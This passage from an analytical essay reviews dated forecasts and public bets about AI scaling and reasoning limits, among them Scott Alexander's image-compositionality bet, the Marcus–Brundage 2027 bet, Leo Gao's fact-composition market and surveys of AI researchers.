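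Companies also choose which successes to announce. ARC Prize published all twelve of Astra's scores, and even the lowest with the adapter was 96.7%, so choosing the best one made little difference. There is no equivalent table for mathematics, and a laboratory that solves a famous problem does not have to list the problems the same model failed to solve or say how many attempts the successful proof took. The proofs show that these systems can sometimes carry out very long and original arguments, but not how often they succeed when a mathematician gives them a new problem.

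## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

A dated forecast can turn out to be wrong because the forecaster chooses the test in advance, whereas a company announcing a success can choose the test after seeing the result. People on both sides have made such forecasts in essays, bets and prediction markets, but few worded them carefully enough to separate the effects of scale, training and architecture.

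### A wall without a date

Marcus gave his best-known warning in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", and that models larger than GPT-3 were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus's essay set no deadline and no test. If he meant that language models would stop getting better at reasoning, the mathematical results of 2026 show he was wrong. He was closer to right if he meant that making the same kind of model bigger would not be enough, since much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, which is much harder to refute because people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

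### Five pictures

In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. In June of that year, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that such errors would go away after "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

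In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander gives the terms of the $100 bet that followed. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would get ten tries at each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
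|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern Branwen |

Alexander won, but it took three years instead of the few months he had expected. He declared victory in September 2022, then withdrew the claim when Surge AI's staff disagreed. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) were also too optimistic. They put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 90%, but no model managed it.

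Surge AI presented the bet as a test of whether "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models" would fix the errors. The result is less clear on that question because the winning model, GPT-4o, differed from DALL-E 2 in design as well as scale. DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into a picture, while GPT-4o generates images token by token, as it does text.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that image models had mastered combining parts into wholes. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on similar ones. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a longer prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right.

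Marcus found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour. He then predicted that people would still find them easily at the end of 2027, because of limitations "inherent in LLMs". That deadline is a year away, and even if he is right about the errors, they won't show that the architecture causes them.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a broader bet on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

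1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description.
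7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check, succeeding on 20 papers out of 20.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Someone betting only for money would need to be about 91% sure that Brundage would win to take his side. Marcus and Brundage class four of the tasks as being at the limit of what the most capable people can do, so Brundage needs AI to manage at least two of those even if it manages all the others. An early Metaculus forecast on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

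On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He already knew of Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which are relevant to the video-game task, though the benchmark's small puzzle games cover much less than "almost any new video game".

The mathematical results of November and December came after his remark. The judges might accept one of them as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but they would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much the human researchers contributed. The Riemann proof doesn't fulfil the tenth task, which requires translating other people's published proofs from different areas of mathematics.

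The judges have broad discretion. They are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has built a system to do it. Brundage could therefore win some tasks without a public demonstration. Several tasks also depend on taste or factual accuracy, so a win for Marcus wouldn't necessarily reflect a limit on reasoning.

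### Two facts and a sum

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without written steps. He opened a prediction market, where people's bets set a running probability. Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* asks whether, by 2026, a model will be able to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Gao's main conditions are unusually specific:

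- The model must be recognisable as a transformer. Minor changes are fine if more data or computing could have had a similar effect.
- It must answer without a chain of thought, and even writing out the two numbers before the sum is against the rules.
- Developers may use RLHF, but they may not train the model on sets of questions like this one. Testers may not put solved examples of such questions in the prompt.
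- The right answer must appear when the software always picks the most likely token.
- Gao may substitute a similar question if he suspects that developers trained on this one.

In the comments, Gao set a higher standard. He wanted a model that is about 99% accurate on very simple facts and sums, and nearly as accurate when it has to combine them. If its accuracy on the separate facts and sums implied 98% on the combined questions, 96% would be acceptable but 70% would not.

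Greenblatt reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 answered Gao's question correctly 128 times out of 128. On a range of similar questions without solved examples, it got 65% right, or 85% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Both scores are well below 96%, but some of Greenblatt's facts were harder than Gao's, such as how many string quartets by Schubert survive. If the model recalled each fact 92% of the time, it would score 85% even if it always combined them correctly. The scores alone therefore don't show whether Opus 4.5 met the higher standard.

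Greenblatt argued that the market should resolve to yes, and in mid-December 2025 traders put the chance at 90%. In September 2026, Subramani found that the market was still unresolved and the price was 68%. He was unsure whether a looped model such as Astra would count as a transformer under Gao's terms, though Astra came out too late to affect the result.

Gao's prediction was wrong about his own example and doubtful for similar questions. But adding two recalled facts takes few serial steps, so the question is a weaker test of serial depth than its fame suggests. Gao's harder version requires one more lookup, to find the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts.

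The resolution of another market depended heavily on loose terms. Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic* was about whether such a model could handle much larger numbers by 2026. It resolved to yes in January 2026, after its creator allowed models that write out their reasoning and tested Claude Opus on 100-digit arithmetic. Outsiders can't check whether Opus's training included arithmetic on large numbers, so the result doesn't show that it extended a method learned on small ones.

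### Optimists with deadlines

The Nautilus essay opens with a failed prediction from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus replied that no radiologist had lost their job to deep learning by 2022. Job losses are a slightly different test, since a program could read scans better than a person without being able to do the rest of the job.

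In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, citing rapid growth in computing hardware and advances in software. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus recounts that he publicly disputed the forecast and that an investor offered to raise the stake in a bet against it to $10 million. Musk's forecast failed, since frontier models were still far worse than people at the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026.

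Dario Amodei was more careful, saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). Because he said only that it could, his forecast doesn't fail if AGI doesn't arrive that year. People still disagree about whether it has arrived. Marcus, for example, disputes a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra is AGI.

DeepMind came closest to predicting that scale alone would be enough when it claimed in 2022 that an agent that can do many tasks and quickly learn more "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position* (2026), which argues for systems of several cooperating agents, quotes this claim. The claim had no deadline, and developers never tested it cleanly because they added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they had reached the limits of scaling.

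The evidence so far goes against relying on size alone for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero far outperformed its base model with the same number of parameters, although this doesn't prove that a vastly larger base model would have failed. Models also grew more slowly than some expected. In the argument that led to their bet, Vitor reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, more than 500 times the size of GPT-3.

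### What surveys of researchers asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025 and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% of all respondents were students. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

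The question covered all current approaches, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether current approaches included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which was only starting to spread when the panel did its work. AGI requires much more than reasoning, so someone could expect language models to become excellent at mathematics and still answer "very unlikely" because they think AGI needs a body or the ability to keep learning. Nobody can score the answers, because the question gave no date.

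Just over half of the respondents also chose to answer the survey's section on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This estimate is more relevant to architectural limits, but it's hard to say what share of a system is symbolic when a neural network writes and runs its own programs.

Researchers' forecasts also change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but that answers differed substantially when the question was about full automation instead. It adds that people who choose to work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

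*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is less direct evidence about the limits of scaling, since a researcher could hold that view precisely because they expect scaling to work.

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts addressed scaling in a report that Stanford University commissions every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel concluded that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data is running short and computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The shortage of data and the cost of computing would affect any architecture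 that needs as much of both. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, was also on the AAAI panel, so the two reports aren't fully independent.

### Which claims failed and which held

Sceptics did worst when they treated a particular failure as a sign that the whole approach had reached its limit. Alexander recalls that in 2020, when GPT-2 couldn't add 2 and 1, Marcus declared that scaling had failed and it was time to consider other approaches. GPT-5 can add very long lists of numbers. The worst forecasts from optimists set early dates for AI to surpass people overall.

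Predictions that models will keep making some silly mistakes have held, but they are easy to satisfy, because even if developers fix every published example, a sceptic only has to find a new one. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists two predictions that "pure LLMs" will still make things up and make stupid errors in 2029, though other architectures may do better. These are even harder to refute, because if a system with loops, tools or a proof checker stops making such errors, Marcus can say it isn't a pure language model.

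People also use the word "scaling" in different ways. The title of a February 2025 column listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page says that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. A Manifold market on whether scaling will lead to AGI counts reinforcement learning and synthetic training data as scaling. Marcus can therefore treat the rise of reasoning models as proof that scaling failed, even though traders in that market can count it as a success for scaling.

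A score of 60% on ARC-AGI-2 apparently also counts as AGI in the same market. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has passed that mark, yet it does very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Gao avoided much of this trouble by listing the model changes he would allow, but even his terms did not cover reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or a model that runs its layers twice.
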